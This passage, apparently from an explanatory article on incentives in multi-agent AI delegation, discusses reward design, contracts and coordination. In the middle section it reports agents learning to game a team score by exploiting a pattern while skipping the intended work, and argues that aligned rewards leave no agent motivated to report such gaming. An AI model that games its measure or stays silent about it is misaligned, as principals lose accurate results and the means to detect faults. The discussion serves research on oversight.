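A developer who trains the whole hierarchy can give the full team value to the orchestrator and to every sub-agent, which leaves no margin for the orchestrator to keep. Zhang's survey shows that developers also reward orchestrators for, among other things, how much parallel work speeds up the task. A reward for speed alone could lead an orchestrator to create sub-agents that cost more than they add, so value minus the cost of computing would be a better target. As of May 2026, Zhang found no published method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop, although that decision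 depends on whether further work is worth its cost.

Delegation requires more than rewards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that an agent delegating a task must also transfer authority and responsibility, set clear roles and boundaries, and have some way to establish trust.

### If the measure of value is wrong

All the guarantees assume that the principal measures value correctly. In Malenfant's game, a team scored perfectly without doing the intended work. Malenfant used a program that rewrote the instructions of a model called Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the team's score. The success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, but the agents almost stopped buying the information that was supposed to make success possible. They had learned that the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this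 pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

In the theory's terms, the agents had found an unknown action that took less effort than the known one and was just as valuable in every case the score covered. No rule for sharing rewards protects a principal whose measure leaves out cases that matter later. Aligned rewards may make the problem harder to notice, because an action that raises only the measured value benefits every agent, so none has a reason to report it.

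A developer might therefore add an inspector that is rewarded for finding faults. This breaks alignment because the inspector does best when the other agents make mistakes, so it seems wise to give it no influence over the work it inspects. Better measurement also costs money. The model in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* distinguishes a coarse evaluation from a costly one and subtracts the cost of evaluation from the user's gain.

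### If agents do not respond as the theory assumes

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can respond to it. It proposes measuring how strongly an agent's behaviour changes with the contract's terms instead of assuming the agent always makes its best choice.

Malenfant ran a similar test, fixing the partner's behaviour and varying both the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. A self-interested agent should buy the information when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of this point on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030. Claude Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, but it bought the information in 98 percent of the decisions where doing so reduced its own payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes gave priority to keeping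 the other agent from making an unsafe choice.

A principal might welcome such an agent, since it helps without being given a large share. But Fable 5 was also the model that stopped buying information early in the full game, so its helpfulness depends on the situation in ways the theory does not capture. These models responded to payoffs described in text, and agents whose owners earn real money may behave differently.

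The theory also assumes that the agents reach a good equilibrium. Giving each agent the full value makes this easier but does not ensure it. In the example with costs of 9 and 16, agent 1 now gains from working if the chance that agent 2 works is above 9 percent, instead of 30, and agent 2 gains from working if the chance that agent 1 works is above 16 percent, instead of 40. Both resting is still an equilibrium, however. If both agents begin training by working in only 5 percent of runs, each will learn that working earns less than it costs.

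Agents with the same goal may still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they say require drivers to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues point out that communication can solve such problems. If one agent announces what it will do, the others can follow, and agents with identical goals have no reason to lie. Communication helps less when there is no time to talk or when the agents do not realize that they are following different conventions.
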